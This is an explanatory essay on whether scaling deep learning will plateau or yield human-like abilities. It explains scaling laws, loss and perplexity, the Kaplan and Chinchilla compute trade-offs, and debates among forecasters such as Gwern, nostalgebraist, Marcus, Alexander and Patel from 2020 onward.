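# Will scaling deep learning plateau or produce human-like abilities? The evidence and the forecasters' debate since 2020

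## What do scaling laws measure, and what would count as a plateau or as emergence?

In machine learning, a scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's performance from its size, the amount of data it learns from and the computing power used to train it. The best-known scaling laws describe large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and its rivals. These models are built with deep learning, a method that tunes a network of many layers of simple calculations on examples until its outputs are good. In January 2020 researchers at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University published formulas for how language models improve as they grow, and forecasters have disagreed ever since about what further growth will bring. Some expect the gains to end once models need more text and hardware than are available. Others expect larger models to gain abilities that smaller ones lack, such as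 learning a task from a few examples or remembering particular events.

The two sides have often argued about different things. People use "plateau" to mean several things, and scaling laws measure how well a model predicts text, which is not the same as measuring its abilities.

### Pretraining and loss

A language model reads and writes in tokens, each of them a word or a piece of a word. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, the model repeatedly takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Each time, the training program slightly adjusts the model's parameters so that the token that actually came next would get a higher probability. Parameters are adjustable numbers that start out random, and their count is the model's size. Nobody has to label the data, because the next token in the text is the correct answer. The preceding words help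 the model predict it. For example, "the cat jumped on the", a phrase from *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024), already narrows down the next word a good deal. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes the same process as training a compressor, since a program that predicts text well can also store it in less space.

Loss measures how badly the model predicts. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model gives "really" a probability of 5 percent after "I", then gives "like" 20 percent, then "chocolate" 10 percent. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those three probabilities:

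$$L = -\frac{\ln 0.05 + \ln 0.20 + \ln 0.10}{3} \approx 2.30$$

A model that was certain of every correct token would have a loss of zero. OpenAI calls the loss log-perplexity in its published figures. Perplexity itself is the exponential of the loss, here 10, which means that the model was on average as unsure as if it had to pick among ten equally likely tokens. Researchers compute the loss on held-out text, which the model never saw in training, so that memorising does not help. Part of the loss is irreducible, meaning that no model could remove it, because people do sometimes like things other than chocolate. The loss also depends on the test text and on how the model cuts text into tokens, so, as Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) warns, figures from different companies are hard to compare.

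Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates it as six operations per parameter per token, with about two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with a billion parameters that reads 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

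Pretraining produces a base model. Companies then post-train it, which today includes a great deal of reinforcement learning, where the model tries tasks and the training program adjusts it towards attempts that score well. Raschka says that, roughly, pretraining gives a model its knowledge and post-training lets it get at that knowledge. Scaling laws of the 2020 kind cover only pretraining. Jared Kaplan, the first-named author of the 2020 study and now chief science officer of Anthropic, likewise writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the pretraining loss figures companies have begun to publish do not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

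### What a power law promises

Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The loss depended strongly on scale and very little on the shape of the network; one ratio of its dimensions could vary by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect. It fell in parallel on books and Wikipedia articles, which the models had not trained on. And it followed power laws, in which multiplying an input by some factor always multiplies the output by a corresponding factor. For a model of the best size for its compute, with plenty of data, the law was

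$$L \propto C^{-0.050}$$

where $L$ is the loss and $C$ the training compute. Since $10^{-0.05}$ is about 0.89, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent, wherever on the curve one starts. From an arbitrary starting loss of 3.00, the law gives this:

| Training compute | Loss | Fall since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 3.00 | |
| 10× | 2.67 | 0.33 |
| 100× | 2.38 | 0.29 |
| 1,000× | 2.12 | 0.26 |
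| 10,000× | 1.89 | 0.23 |
| 100,000× | 1.69 | 0.21 |
| 1,000,000× | 1.50 | 0.18 |

Each row uses ten times as much compute as the one above it, and the loss falls by a little less each time. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. The law predicts these diminishing returns, as Kaplan and colleagues wrote, so they don't show that it has broken. They are hard to see on the usual graphs because both axes are logarithmic, which makes the curve look like a straight line sloping down. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) redraws those graphs. It treats the reciprocal of the loss as a measure of accuracy, finds that the compute needed grows as the twentieth power of the accuracy wanted, and describes the laws as "poor but predictable scaling".

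That verdict is right about the loss, but the formula can't tell us how much an 11 percent fall in loss improves what a model can do. The same essay estimates that GPT-3 took roughly 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 roughly 70 times that of GPT-3. By the 2020 exponent, each step should have cut the loss by only about 19 percent, yet users could easily see the difference.

### Four things people call a plateau

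The formula itself could stop holding, so that the loss no longer falls as predicted even though a company keeps raising compute, model size and data together. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of this in their range but said that it must happen eventually, because their power law goes to zero if extended forever, while the irreducible loss of natural language is above zero. This makes a bend in the curve hard to interpret. Lang points out in *Leon Lang's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, that the bend may come only from the irreducible part of the loss. Suppose that half of a loss of 3.00 is irreducible and the other half follows the power law perfectly. The first tenfold increase in compute then lowers the total by 5.4 percent and the sixth by only 3.9 percent. The line flattens on a logarithmic graph, although the part that training can reduce still follows the power law.

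Progress can also plateau because the inputs stop growing, even if the scaling law still holds. The cause may be a shortage of text, chips or money, or a decision to spend on something else. Saturation occurs when only one input runs short and increasing the others stops helping; a larger model trained on the same text, for example, hardly improves. OpenAI before 2026 may be an example of inputs that stopped growing. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum commenter gw (2026) argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, which would explain a nearly flat loss without any failure of the law. gw treats this as the default hypothesis and does not claim to have shown it.

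Abilities might also stop improving while the loss keeps falling. Loss is an average over all tokens, most of which have little to do with whether a model can prove a theorem or plan a week's work, so a model could lower its loss just by getting better at predicting punctuation and boilerplate. No scaling law for loss rules this out. Conversely, abilities can improve while the loss barely changes, which would look like a plateau to someone tracking only the loss. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's pretraining changed little between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, and nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning at length before they answer.

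Finally, people say "plateau" when progress per year slows down. The scaling formula doesn't include time, so yearly progress can slow while the law still holds. With the 2020 exponent, loss falls 11 percent a year if compute grows tenfold annually, and about 5 percent if it grows threefold. Whether yearly progress has slowed also depends on the measure. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) use figures that OpenAI released for 13 of its models, and find that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, as nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024–2026), so it was already rising faster in 2025, when the loss was still falling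 slowly.

### The weak and the strong scaling hypothesis

"Scaling works" is similarly ambiguous. In a philosophy of science manuscript, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin split it into two claims. The weak scaling hypothesis is that loss on held-out data falls as a power law of training compute. The strong scaling hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities appear unexpectedly as the loss falls.

They judge the weak hypothesis falsifiable, since the loss could flatten, as sceptics have often predicted. But they find it uninteresting, because few people would care whether the curve held if lower loss had no connection with what models can do. At one point they require an exponent between 0.1 and 0.35 in size, so the 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues measured for language would refute the hypothesis. A pure power law also has to fail eventually because of the irreducible loss. A fairer test is whether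 the reducible part of the loss keeps falling along a line fitted beforehand. "Uninteresting" also seems too harsh. Engineers use these laws to choose designs on small models before training large ones, as the manuscript itself notes, and Kaplan writes that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining.

In their view, the strong hypothesis is the one that matters, but nobody can falsify it as it stands because it does not specify which abilities will appear or when. If a hoped-for ability fails to appear, a defender can always say that a larger model will have it. Requiring that the ability be unforeseeable makes the hypothesis even harder to test, because a correct forecast would show that the ability was not emergent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, made much the same complaint about OpenAI's figures. Don't Worry About the Vase reprints his remark that nobody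 on Earth had predicted which abilities would arrive at which level of loss.

The usual argument for expecting abilities to come from prediction is what Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the compression hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model has too little room to memorise everything it reads, so it must find regularities to predict unseen text. Because those regularities come from the world that people write about, a good enough predictor would end up with something like a model of that world. Some small-scale evidence comes from language models trained on the moves of the board game Othello, which form an internal picture of the board that affects the moves they choose. It is unclear how far this generalises. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues compared the loss to the size of an economy, whose smooth growth doesn't reveal which inventions lie behind it, and suggested that smooth gains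 in prediction might likewise hide qualitative changes.

The strong hypothesis can still be tested if someone drops the requirement of surprise and names an ability, a way to measure it and a level of compute in advance. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend roughly that, along with registering predictions before the experiment. They also worry that a test that works on people may not measure the same thing in a machine, which matters for any claim of "human-like" ability. Psychologists trust tests of whether an ape understands what others know because the results of different tests agree, and because apes' social lives give them a reason to have the skill. No comparable account exists for language models.

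An emergent ability is one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider absence followed by presence too loose a standard, since it would make every skill a child acquires emergent, and they require a jump that is both sharp and unpredictable. Researchers dispute whether such jumps are real or result from how the tests are scored. In-context learning means picking up a task from examples or instructions in the prompt, with no change to the model's parameters. For example, given three English words with their translations into an invented language, a model works out the rule and translates a fourth. Episodic memory is memory for particular past events, with their time and setting, such as one's first day at school. It does not include general knowledge, such as the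 fact that schools exist.

### Two trajectories

In 2024 the newsletter AI Snake Oil argued strongly for the plateau view. It held that people had misread the predictability of scaling and that developers were already near the limit of high-quality text. It saw virtually no chance that scaling alone would lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. If this view is right, larger base models should gain less and less from their size as text runs short, and their loss should end up above what the formula gives for their compute. Each further tenfold increase in compute should also improve scores on tests of ability by less. In-context learning should work only for tasks that resemble the training text, and a model should keep track of particular events only within its context window, the text it can take into account at one time.

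In the rival trajectory, base models stay close to the fitted curve through several more tenfold increases. Larger models should then do things that smaller ones cannot do at all from the same prompt, and should learn more from each example they see. Kaplan and colleagues saw an early hint of this in 2020, when they found that larger models made better use of the preceding text as a passage went on. Human-like memory for events should also start to appear without anyone building a separate system for it.

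Both sides expect the loss to fall by smaller and smaller amounts, so seeing this happen is not evidence for either. If progress stalls at a company that was not adding compute, we learn little about what more compute would do, and an ability that appears after reinforcement learning may have nothing to do with a larger base model. The most informative comparison would be between base models trained with known amounts of compute. Companies rarely share such data, as Kaplan acknowledges, and the chart that OpenAI published in November 2026 plots loss against date. Raschka welcomed the chart and asked for the same plot against training compute.

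## What did forecasters argue between GPT-3 in 2020 and mid-2024?

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, four months after Kaplan and colleagues published their formulas. It had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2, with almost the same design, and its loss fell about as far as the formulas predicted. The arguments that followed were mostly about what OpenAI's paper called few-shot learning, which is in-context learning from several examples. For example, a user could type in three countries with their capitals, add a fourth country, and have GPT-3 supply the missing capital. The same method worked with varying success for translation, sums and unscrambling words. If this ability came from size alone, another hundredfold increase in size might produce an ability just as new.

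### Gwern's argument from prediction

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern made the fullest case for scale in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). GPT-3 surprised him because other large models had led him to think that the scaling curves were starting to bend and that growth beyond about 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify.

His argument is about what a model still has to learn once it has learned the easy things. He measures loss in bits per character, which means averaging over characters instead of tokens and taking logarithms to base 2. His rough figures are these:

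| Loss (bits per character) | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing; it guesses at random |
| about 5 | How common each letter and the space are |
| 3 to 4 | Spelling and punctuation, though it still writes gibberish |
| under 3 | Which words tend to occur near each other |
| about 2 | Enough about word order for sentences to start making sense |
| 1 to 2 | Enough to sound human for a few sentences |
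| about 0.7 | As much as a human reader |

What a model learns late in training barely lowers its loss. Readers notice the wrong pronoun in "Janelle ate some ice cream, because he likes sweet things", yet a model that never makes this mistake improves by less than 0.02 bits per character over one that picks pronouns at random. Remembering that someone in a story has died improves the loss by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. Gwern concludes that "the last bits are deepest", arguing that good models fall short of human readers mostly in reasoning and in understanding cause and effect and other people's motives, so a model that closes the gap must have learned these.

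The claim that a network can't close the gap by memorising restates the compression hypothesis, but Gwern also describes how memorising might give way to something better. He pictures a large network as many smaller ones that compete to predict the text. A list of memorised sums is easier to learn than a method of adding, so the smaller networks that memorise do better at first. But internet text contains too many different sums to memorise, and eventually the simplest way to predict them all is to add. He thinks few-shot learning arose in the same way, because the text contains so many slightly different tasks that a general method for picking up tasks eventually works better than learning each one separately.

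Gwern's strong scaling hypothesis is that bigger networks will keep gaining abilities in this way without new designs. In his weak version, which he attributes to DeepMind, researchers must first invent the right parts, roughly one for each module of a mammal's brain, and can then scale up each one. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin use the same two names differently, to distinguish falling loss from new abilities.

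He had known for years the argument that a perfect predictor of text would have to be intelligent, but it had seemed too much like a magic trick. He thought that reaching that point might take more text than exists or impossibly large models, or that the model might keep learning facts without ever learning to reason. GPT-3 persuaded him because it showed new abilities at a price companies could afford. He estimated that training it cost about $5 million and thought that using 100 to 1,000 times as much compute was feasible.

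Much therefore depends on the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which Gwern seems to have measured wrongly. He says the loss fell by about half, from 3.3 to 1.73, and that a thousand times more compute would bring it to 1.24. But 3.3 is the base-2 logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity of about 10, while the formula behind the other two figures uses natural logarithms. In natural logarithms, GPT-2's loss is 2.30, and GPT-3's is only about 25 percent lower. If anything, this correction helps his case, because if a 25 percent drop was enough to produce what he saw in GPT-3, the further 28 percent drop he projected looks more promising than he thought.

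Gwern did not claim to know what a larger model would learn, and said that as far as he knew, nobody else knew either. He harshly criticized experts who had forecast failure without writing down any task or number that would change their minds. He ended the essay's summary by asking whether the 2020s would bring "sigmoid or singularity", a sigmoid being an S-shaped curve that levels off.

Gwern (2022), in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, reported two years later that "the curves have not bent". This time he also made predictions. He expected parameter counts to stop growing, because new scaling laws from DeepMind implied that existing models had been trained on too little text for their size. He also expected scaling to succeed next in video generation, and continual learning to emerge on its own in models that kept training as new data arrived. He allowed that scaling might disappoint in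 the following two years, though most of his reasons had little to do with the models, such as hostile researchers, a weak economy or a war over Taiwan. In a note added later, he says his most important error was predicting that the big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. OpenAI launched ChatGPT six months after the original essay.

### Was GPT-3 really smarter than GPT-2?

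The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), an enthusiastic user of GPT-2, called the GPT-3 paper disappointing within days of its release. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, one example improved GPT-3's score, but further examples added little. To him, this did not look like learning from the examples. He later found a graph he had missed, which showed larger models gaining more from examples. He thought it was more impressive, but not enough to change his mind.

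The arithmetic results puzzled him more. OpenAI had put 50 solved sums in front of each question, which should have been unnecessary if GPT-3 had learned ordinary arithmetic from its training text. If it could instead work out the rules of any formal system from examples, the sums would help, but then OpenAI had found something extraordinary and barely looked at it. In the comments he suggested testing it on "fake arithmetics", where symbols such as the plus sign have other meanings. His favorite result, which OpenAI had treated as minor, was that GPT-3, given the definition of a made-up word such as "farduddle", used the word properly in a sentence in all six tries.

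One commenter replied that when OpenAI released GPT-2, it predicted that a larger model would have more general abilities, and that this had now come true. Another, dxu, listed eight tests on which scores stayed flat or noisy as models grew and then rose sharply, and compared this to a phase change in physics. nostalgebraist thought this was a fair and important point until he went back to the graphs, where he saw only noise from too little data. In December 2021 he still endorsed most of his post, but he had dropped the claim that the GPT-3 paper was about the least interesting of its kind. He also admitted he had missed that OpenAI seriously meant people to use its models by prompting them.

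A better version of the objection came from nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*. He breaks the enthusiasts' argument into four steps:

1. More compute and data will keep lowering the loss, without new ideas.
2. The loss could fall all the way to the irreducible loss.
3. A model that predicted text that well would have a large share of human abilities.
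4. Each affordable reduction in loss makes a model noticeably smarter.

He accepts the first three and doubts the fourth. The abilities that matter might depend on the last small amount of loss above the irreducible part, where gains would be too small to measure without a far larger test set. This worry is serious because Gwern himself claims that the last bits are deepest, and under a power law those bits also take the most compute to learn.

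The enthusiasts' evidence for the fourth step was that GPT-3 was smarter than GPT-2. But nostalgebraist points out that on most of the tests in OpenAI's paper, GPT-3 did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained further on each task. He thinks prompting measures both whether a model can do a task and whether it can guess which task the tester means. He cites experiments by the blogger janus on translation from French. When GPT-3 failed without examples, it often had not attempted to translate at all, and a clearer prompt produced much of the improvement that examples did.

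The comparison with BERT is limited, though, because two models with the same score on a test easy enough for BERT-Large may still differ a great deal on harder ones. nostalgebraist had planned a section making much the same complaint about the standard tests. He forecast that larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would be more reliable, but not smart in any way that GPT-2 was not, and still weak at abstract reasoning compared with their other skills. He published the draft with a warning that he no longer fully endorsed all of it. He added that early results from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, showed some of the sudden jumps that he had said were very hard to find.

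### Marcus, Alexander and the failed prompts

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had criticised neural networks for decades, argued in Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that the formulas of Kaplan and colleagues describe how well a model predicts words, which is not the same as comprehension. He added that the formulas are only observations, like Moore's law about computer chips, which held for decades before it arguably began to slow. He thought the gains from scaling might already be slowing too, since DeepMind and Google had reported that size helped later models less with toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense than with fluency.

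Marcus wanted researchers to combine neural networks with symbol manipulation, in which a program applies explicit rules to symbols, as a spreadsheet does. Such rules work on any input, even one unlike earlier inputs. His main example was a 2021 contest to play NetHack, a dungeon game that generates a new map each time. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by three to one. The result is a good argument against relying on the game-playing networks of 2021, but it is little evidence of what a larger language model would do.

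The blogger Scott Alexander answered in *My Bet* in June 2022 with a small experiment. Marcus had published lists of prompts that GPT-2 and then GPT-3 had completed absurdly, and Alexander gave them to a newer version of GPT-3. It correctly completed between five and seven of the nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly one marks, and Alexander scored it 4.5 out of 6 on the prompts that GPT-3 had failed. For example, GPT-2 had continued "I grew up in Mykonos. I speak fluent" with "Creole", and the newer model wrote "Greek". Alexander granted that humans might have a kind of intelligence that these models would never reach, but argued that Marcus had not identified it with any of his examples.

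Marcus replied in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that his argument had never depended on particular examples. Companies could fix any given mistake, he argued, but he and his collaborator Ernest Davis could always find more of the same kinds because the models still had no internal model of the world. Davis also pointed out that Alexander had retested only prompts that the old models got wrong, so he could find improvement but not backsliding. Because these models answer partly at random, even an unchanged model would get some of its old failures right the second time. Across all the prompts that he and Marcus had published for GPT-3, Davis found a more modest improvement, and some answers got worse.

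Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find plenty of failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander declined the bet in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he expected the same. He questioned how failures in a system that is still improving could show that it will stop improving. GPT-2 had about a billion parameters and GPT-3 about 100 billion, and he guessed, in what he called an irresponsible estimate, that the human brain has the equivalent of 100 trillion. He also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73 percent, while GPT-3 scored 63 percent. Since nobody thinks a five-year-old lacks some part of the brain that adults use for reasoning, he argued, a model of the world may simply be what enough pattern-matching produces. He put the chance that this was true at close to fifty percent.

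Marcus, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, objected that he had offered evidence, not proof, and that BIG-bench had since shown some skills improving with size while others did not. "The stuff that isn't scaling is the 'wall'," he wrote. He put the chance that AI would need a new paradigm at 90 percent, compared with Alexander's 60 percent. He said he would post a video admitting he had been wrong if GPT-10 were simply a larger GPT-3 and could take in whole novels and films and answer subtle questions about the characters' motives.

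### Patel's believer and sceptic

In December 2023, most of a year after GPT-4 came out, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2023) wrote up the dispute in *Will scaling work?* as a debate between two invented characters, a believer and a sceptic. They answer each other more directly than the real disputants usually did.

The sceptic first estimates that a model able to write a scientific paper would need about 100,000 times more text than seems to be available, and argues that a series of small efficiency improvements won't make up the difference. The believer answers that models can produce their own training data. Once a model solves a hard problem one time in a hundred, reinforcement learning can reward the successful attempt, which raises the success rate and eventually lets the model solve harder problems. The believer says this only requires the model to be better at judging answers than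 at producing them. The sceptic replies that reinforcement learning has so far brought out abilities a model already had, and that nobody has shown it adding new ones.

The arrival of reasoning models supports the believer's view on this point, but not the 2020 argument, which was about what a network would learn from predicting more text.

The believer then points to steady gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. The sceptic has read a random sample of the questions and finds that they mostly test recall, such as who was president of the United States when Bill Clinton was born. He prefers SWE-bench, which tests models on real programming tasks and on which GPT-4 scored 1.7 percent. SWE-bench was the better test because a model can't pass it by looking up facts. Models have since become good at such work. The sceptic's other evidence is weaker. He notes that Google's Gemini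 Ultra used an estimated five times the compute of GPT-4 and scored about the same, but as the believer says, Google may have been behind on methods.

The last disagreement is about whether better prediction amounts to understanding. The believer argues that the most compact way to predict a physics textbook is to learn the physics, and adds that training on computer code makes models better at reasoning in ordinary language, which would be odd if they only stored phrases. The sceptic agrees that intelligence involves finding compact descriptions, but says that the training process found this one and the model only contains it. Similarly, the sceptic says, learning relativity at school doesn't make someone cleverer than Plato. The sceptic also notes that GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother but fail to say who her son was. In-context learning may answer the objection about training, because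 there the trained model has to find the pattern itself.

Patel sides with the believer, at 70 to 30. He seems to do so mainly because the believers had predicted the course of events, whereas no sceptic had predicted a system that performed like GPT-4 while only looking things up.

### A law for loss and none for abilities

In mid-2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write AI Snake Oil, argued that no law predicts which abilities a lower loss will bring, so nobody had good grounds for extrapolating. Gwern had already conceded the first point but took the run of surprises so far as a reason to expect more.

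They also described how the surprises might end. If models can do little beyond the tasks represented in their training text, more text will stop adding abilities once it no longer introduces new tasks. They called the evidence on this incomplete and only leaned towards this view, because language models had done poorly on tests of how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar tasks.

They also warned that a trend line doesn't show when the trend is about to stop. Processor clock speeds levelled off in the 2000s, when manufacturers decided that raising them further was not worth the cost. Model size could level off too, they thought, because price was now holding customers back more than capability was. GPT-4o already cost a quarter as much as GPT-4 and was about as capable or better. Choosing to stop making models bigger need not stop progress in general. Manufacturers found other ways to make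 computers faster after clock speeds levelled off.

Narayanan and Kapoor were closer to Patel's sceptic on data that models generate for themselves. They thought such data was good for filling particular gaps. Systems that learn by playing against themselves had mastered Go, and they thought this method might also work for programming, but they expected few other fields to benefit as much. In a footnote, they allowed that emergent abilities would become predictable if someone found a measure that changed smoothly with scale, but they expected such a measure to be difficult to find.

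### What evidence could settle

Time or a little testing could settle many of these disputes. Later results should show whether larger models stay near the curve for loss and whether developers find substitutes for scarce text. dxu and nostalgebraist could have settled their dispute over sudden jumps by running more questions per test, since noise shrinks as the sample grows. Alexander could have given each of Marcus's prompts to both models several times. Anyone with access to GPT-3 could have tested it on the fake arithmetics.

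Other disputes would continue whatever the results were. Marcus and Alexander both predicted that GPT-4 would blunder less often but still blunder, and they went on disagreeing about whether such a system understands anything. OpenAI described few-shot learning as "meta-learning", but nostalgebraist noticed that a footnote defined the term so broadly that it covered both learning a new task and recognising one already learned.

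The meaning of the "wall" has also changed. In a later interview with the magazine Communications of the ACM, Marcus said his 2022 essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence. He did argue that in the essay, but he also wrote that deep learning might already be near diminishing returns. The next few models could provide evidence against diminishing returns, but almost any progress short of general intelligence is consistent with the larger claim.

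The word "scaling" causes the most confusion, because forecasters used it to mean different things. Patel's 70 percent is the chance that scale, together with better algorithms and hardware, produces artificial general intelligence by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor dismissed only scaling on its own, so they and Patel could both be right. Marcus said he would count it as a paradigm shift if a language model became one component of a larger system with a symbolic memory. But in 2020 Gwern was already imagining a language model as the backbone of a planning agent trained by reinforcement learning on thousands of tasks, and in 2021 nostalgebraist allowed that language models might become parts of a general intelligence. If someone built such an agent with a symbolic memory, all three could say they had anticipated it.

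## Why do returns fall when a model outgrows its data?

Patel's sceptic worried that text would run out, and Narayanan and Kapoor thought developers were already close to that point. Scaling laws can be used to estimate how much a shortage of text limits a model's performance. A model can only learn from the text it reads, so beyond some size, adding parameters improves it little. Studies in 2020 and 2022 measured this effect, and their results implied very different ways for developers to spend more compute.

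### The laws of 2020

Kaplan and colleagues fitted separate laws for model size, data and compute. For model size, they trained models of many sizes on their whole dataset until the loss had almost stopped falling. A standard run had 250,000 steps of about half a million tokens each, or 131 billion tokens, which was about six passes through the dataset. For data, they trained one design with roughly 700 million parameters on smaller and smaller parts of the dataset, stopping when the loss on held-out text no longer improved. For compute, they compared models of different sizes and kept the one with the lowest loss for each amount of compute.

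| Input in short supply | Law | Fall in loss when it doubles | Fall in loss when it grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, $N$ | $L \propto N^{-0.076}$ | 5% | 16% |
| Tokens of text, $D$ | $L \propto D^{-0.095}$ | 6% | 20% |
| Compute, $C$ | $L \propto C^{-0.050}$ | 3% | 11% |

Each law holds only while the other inputs are plentiful. To describe what happens when both size and data are limited, they combined the first two:

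$$L(N,D) = \left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D} + \frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

Here $\alpha_N$ and $\alpha_D$ are the exponents for size and data, and $N_c$ and $D_c$ are fitted constants. If the model keeps growing while the amount of text stays fixed, the first term in the brackets approaches zero and the loss levels off at the value given by the data law. To avoid this saturation, a model eight times larger needs about five times as much text.

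A company with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and a longer training run. Kaplan and colleagues wrote, "Big models may be more important than big data." They found that larger models reached any given loss after reading fewer tokens. The method that used the least compute was to train a very large model and stop when its loss was about 10 percent above its eventual level. They calculated that this took 65 percent less compute than training a smaller model until its loss had almost stopped falling. By their law, a company with ten times the compute should make its model about 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text.

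### Where these laws contradict each other

The same study showed that this advice could not work forever. If text grows so slowly, the loss can fall only as about $C^{-0.03}$ under the data law, but the compute law predicts a faster fall, as $C^{-0.050}$. Eventually the compute law must predict a lower loss than any model could reach with that much text.

Kaplan and colleagues put this point at about 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and 10⁴ petaflop-days of compute (roughly 9 × 10²³ operations), with a loss of about 1.7. They warned that the figures could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. The estimate is sensitive even to rounding, since recalculating it from their rounded constants gives about ten times as much compute and a loss near 1.5.

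Their cautious interpretation was that the laws break down at or before the crossing. They also conjectured, more boldly, that a model at that point may have extracted all the reliable information in text. If so, language models of this design would reach their best performance there, and 1.7 would be roughly the irreducible loss.

In January 2020, "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" put the crossing at about 10⁴ petaflop-days and described it as many orders of magnitude away. GPT-3, announced that May, used more than a third of that compute. If Forethought's estimate is right that GPT-4 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, GPT-4 used about 25 times the compute at the crossing. It was plainly a better model than GPT-3, which is hard to reconcile with a ceiling at 10⁴ petaflop-days, even if that figure is off by a factor of ten. The contradiction at the crossing shows a problem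 with adding so little text as models grow, and a different plan might avoid it.

### Chinchilla

Many developers followed the 2020 advice. GPT-3 and DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher were both trained on 300 billion tokens, and a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia was trained on 270 billion. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) asked whether these models were too big for the amount of text they were trained on. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens.

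They analysed the runs in three ways. One was to train each size of model for several different lengths of time and note which size did best at each amount of compute. Another was to fix nine compute budgets and vary the model size within each. The loss made a valley, because a small model had too few parameters and a large one used up the budget before it had read enough. The bottom of the valley was the best size for that budget. Finally, they fitted a formula to the loss of all the runs:

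$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The published values are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. $E$ is the irreducible loss. The second term is the extra loss from having only $N$ parameters, even with perfect training, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited sample of text for a limited number of steps.

These exponents and the much smaller ones of 2020 measure different things. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the whole loss as if it could fall to zero, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues applied their exponents only to the part above $E$. Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* identifies the assumption of a zero floor as a source of bias in the early exponents. Under the 2022 formula with unlimited text, going from one billion to ten billion parameters cuts the size term by 54 percent but the total loss by only 9 percent.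 Someone who assumed a floor of zero would therefore report an exponent of about 0.04 instead of 0.34.

The best split of compute follows from the formula. Compute is about $6ND$, so on a fixed budget a model with 1 percent more parameters must read about 1 percent fewer tokens. The extra parameters reduce the size term by $\alpha$ percent, and the lost tokens raise the data term by $\beta$ percent. The best model is the one where these changes cancel:

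$$\alpha \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The best model size therefore grows as $C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, model size and text should both grow as the square root of compute. The three methods gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 for model size, compared with 0.73 in 2020. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the text should double whenever model size doubles.

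To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute as Gopher. On the MMLU exam, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher 60.0 percent. Chinchilla did better in 51 of the 57 subjects and worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics. Some of the gain may have come from Chinchilla's better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. A smaller experiment used the same training method for both models. With 10²¹ operations each, a 2.80-billion-parameter model chosen by the new rule beat a 4.74-billion-parameter model chosen by the old one.

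### Saturation in numbers

The published formula shows what Gopher's designers could have gained from making it bigger.

| Model | Irreducible loss | Extra loss from limited size | Extra loss from limited text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher: 280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 1.69 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Chinchilla: 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
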